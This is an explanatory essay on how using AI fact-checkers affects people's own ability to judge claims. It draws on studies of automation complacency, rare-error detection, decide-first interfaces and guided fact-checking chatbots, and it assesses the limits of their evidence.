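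People who ask an AI about every doubtful claim get less practice at judging claims themselves. Practice can matter a lot. The content raters described earlier improved so much with experience that seeing the AI's evidence no longer made them significantly more accurate. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one regular AI user said their programming skills were getting rusty because AI now wrote all their code.

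An accurate AI also gives its users little practice at catching its mistakes. Suppose someone asks about 20 claims a week.

| | Wrong once in 10 answers | Wrong once in 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 1,000 answers | 100 | 5 |
| Average time between mistakes | Half a week | Ten weeks |
| Chance that 30 careful checks find no mistake | 4% | 86% |

People who use a fact-checker that often makes mistakes soon learn to be careful, but if mistakes are rare, someone could check 30 answers, find nothing wrong and reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

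The second system is still better for most purposes. If its users caught none of its mistakes, they would accept 5 wrong answers in every 1,000, while users who caught half of the first system's mistakes would accept 50. Rare mistakes are a bigger problem when a single one can do serious harm, or when an organisation relies on people to catch them.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) argues that a system that is wrong 5% of the time encourages reliance in a way that one that is wrong 30% of the time does not. It found that Gemini 3 Flash got about 4.5% of news questions wrong and GPT-5 about 14%. An experiment with 577 people by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, supports the argument. Participants used a diagram-drawing AI less after they had seen it make more errors.

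Paying people to stay alert becomes expensive as mistakes become rarer, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose each check takes 50 cents' worth of a rater's time and always reveals any mistake. To make checking worthwhile for the rater, the bonus for each mistake caught would have to be at least $5 if one answer in 10 is wrong, and at least $100 if one in 200 is.

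### Evidence from cockpits and screening rooms

Researchers have studied this problem in aviation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software watched for faults. For some people the software's reliability stayed the same, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing faults the software missed.

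People caught software failures very efficiently when watching for them was their only task, however reliable the software was. A reader who sees an AI verdict while doing something else may therefore be at more risk than a rater whose whole job is to check it. But Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, found that people got steadily worse at monitoring a highly reliable system as they gained experience with it. Those who trusted automation more also did worse.

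People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that this happens even to trained radiologists and airport security staff, and that researchers have found it hard to prevent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people who label data for AI systems. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors. But in one experiment where only 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half the targets, and combining more judgements made the group miss even more.

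A majority vote can miss more of an AI's mistakes than the individual raters do. If each of five raters independently misses 60% of the mistakes, the majority will miss 68%. A platform that uses majority votes to catch rare AI mistakes should therefore first test how many of them its raters catch individually.

These studies used simulated cockpits and visual searches, so they can only suggest what happens in fact-checking. In a more recent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people supervised an AI programming agent. They readily identified faulty code when it visibly failed a test, but they often missed hidden defects while feeling highly confident. A wrong fact-check is usually more like a hidden defect, because nothing on the screen shows that it is wrong.

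### A month of discussing headlines with GPT-4o

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tracked people's own judgement over a month. Their 67 participants, from the United States and Britain, completed sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session they first judged four headlines with pictures, half of them real and half AI-generated fakes. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Afterwards they judged those items again, then judged new ones without help.

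| Comparison | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Same items, with the AI and before it | +21.3 |
| New items after using the AI, week 4 and week 0 | −15.3 |
| Items judged before using the AI, week 4 and week 0 | −6.8 (not significant) |

The chatbot helped people while they were using it, but afterwards their accuracy on new items fell from session to session. Their accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while their accuracy on real ones hardly changed.

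The 15-point fall compares scores straight after using the AI in the first session with scores at the same point in the last. MIT News wrongly describes it as a decline since before the study started. The scores from the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. Those scores fell by less than half as much, a drop that could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired, or temporarily dependent on the AI, after a long conversation with it.

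The study's biggest weakness is that no group did the same tasks without AI. People might have become bored or careless over three 40-minute sessions anyway. The sessions also used different items, and the analysis adjusted for differences between people but not between items. A harder set of fakes in week 4 could therefore look like a loss of skill.

The sample was small too. The researchers recruited 105 people, but 28 dropped out and another 10 failed too many attention checks. Those who stayed may have reacted to the AI differently from those who left.

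The study used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but participants still had a very accurate fact-checker because the researchers removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong during preparation. For the same reason, the study cannot show whether people got worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. A newer model might teach people better, but only if its developers designed it to teach.

The study is good evidence that repeated use of a persuasive chatbot did not make people better at spotting fakes, but weaker evidence that it made them worse. Participants' impressions of their own progress were unreliable, since MIT News reports that about a quarter felt they were improving as their performance declined. Rani and colleagues cite research in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using AI, so a loss of skill is plausible.

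### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A fact-checker could make people think by asking for their own verdict before showing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

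Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after answering, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers analysed the three delayed designs as one group, then compared the three with one another and found no significant differences between them.

| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Delayed suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
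| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Delaying the AI's suggestions reduced over-reliance. People followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time instead of 64%. But when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI, and the delay did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with delayed suggestions and 72% with immediate ones. At those rates, the delay would lower overall accuracy if the AI was right more than about 79% of the time.

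That threshold is very rough because it depends on small differences between rounded averages. But it suggests that a highly accurate fact-checker should use this design only for claims where a mistake would do serious harm.

People rated the delayed designs as more complex, and they tended to like and trust a design less when it helped them resist the AI's mistakes. The benefit for the whole task, including the choice of replacement, was clear only among people who enjoy thinking hard. The experiment did not test anyone later without the AI, so it shows that making people decide first can reduce over-reliance, but not that it preserves their skill.

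### Questions and guided steps

A chatbot might teach people more by asking questions than by giving answers. In Rani and colleagues' study, people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions were better at detecting fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), although they tended to do slightly worse during the conversation. But they had also done better before using the AI, so the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

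Two randomised experiments tested designs of this kind more directly. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) showed people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions. Some participants used a chatbot that asked them questions in five steps, such as whether the picture matched the caption and where the claim came from, before it gave a verdict. Others saw links, a written fact-check or unrelated news.

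Only the chatbot significantly improved discernment straight away, and the gain was very small, at 0.097 standard deviations. All three kinds of fact-check made people slightly less willing to share false claims. A week later, the researchers retested 2,142 people, who had no help this time, and no format had a lasting advantage.

The chatbot group's discernment fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale between the two tests, relative to the group that saw unrelated news. The researchers interpret this as a real decline, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Losing the chatbot's initial gain of 0.07 points would also produce a drop of about this size. The experiment therefore suggests that people learned nothing lasting, and provides little evidence that the chatbot harmed their judgement.

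*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested a more structured approach with 961 Americans. One group used a guided fact-checker that let them investigate the source, earlier fact-checks, evidence or opposing arguments, and asked for their own judgement along the way. A second group used a version that gave a verdict with its sources. A third read unrelated news, and a fourth checked claims using whatever websites or tools they liked.

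| Group | Accuracy straight after | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided checking | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Verdict with sources | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Own search | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |

Guided checking worked no better than receiving a verdict, either immediately or later. Both groups remembered some of what they had learned about the original claims, but on new claims they did no better, and not significantly worse, than people who had read unrelated news. One session with the AI therefore seems to have left their skill roughly unchanged.

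The result for people who searched for themselves is striking but less certain. The researchers added this group later instead of assigning people to all four groups at random. Only 45.8% returned for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups, and those who returned may have been better at the task. To cancel the group's advantage over the people who read unrelated news, those who did not return would have had to average about 48% on the new claims, which is a large but possible gap.

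The researchers also did not record which sources these people used, so some may have asked a chatbot. Unlike the AI groups, these people did not lose a tool between practice and test.

Practice without AI also has drawbacks. Participants rated the self-search group's second session 3.5 out of 5, while every other session scored at least 4.4. In separate interviews with eight people, many gave up within five minutes when checking a claim unaided, and one complained that the guided version took much longer than Google. A company that trains or selects its fact-checker on user ratings would probably drop the features that make people do more of the work.

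One short session may be too little to teach anyone to identify misinformation, with or without AI. Jaidka and colleagues cite an hour-long, in-person course in India that did not measurably improve this ability. Churina and colleagues suggest that future versions could ask people to work out the verdict again later, or quiz them between uses.

### When losing the skill matters

Losing some skill may be acceptable if an accurate fact-checker is always available. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. Suppose someone judges 75% of claims correctly alone, and years of using an AI that is right 95% of the time reduce this to 65%. If they use the AI for more than a third of claims and accept its verdicts, they will still judge more claims correctly overall than they did before.

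This argument works best for routine questions that an AI answers reliably, especially when the user would not otherwise check. A platform that wants to correct a common rumour quickly has little reason to make readers work through five steps first. Churina and colleagues accept that verdicts suit this purpose, but recommend unaided practice when teachers or community groups want people to learn.

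The argument is weaker for social media, because people have to suspect a claim before they ask about it. Someone who scrolls past 200 posts and checks two still relies on their own judgement for the other 198. If long-term use makes people miss more fakes, they may also ask about fewer of them, and even an accurate fact-checker cannot help with a post nobody asks about.

People also need their own skills when the AI is least reliable, such as in the first hours of a breaking story. They need them too when they lose access to the AI, as the Arab fact-checking organisations that used Full Fact's tools did.

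The argument fails most clearly for content raters and professional fact-checkers, whose job includes catching the AI's mistakes. Their organisations could have them judge some claims without AI each week and compare the results with carefully checked answers. This would keep them in practice and reveal any decline in their judgement, though those claims would take longer to check.
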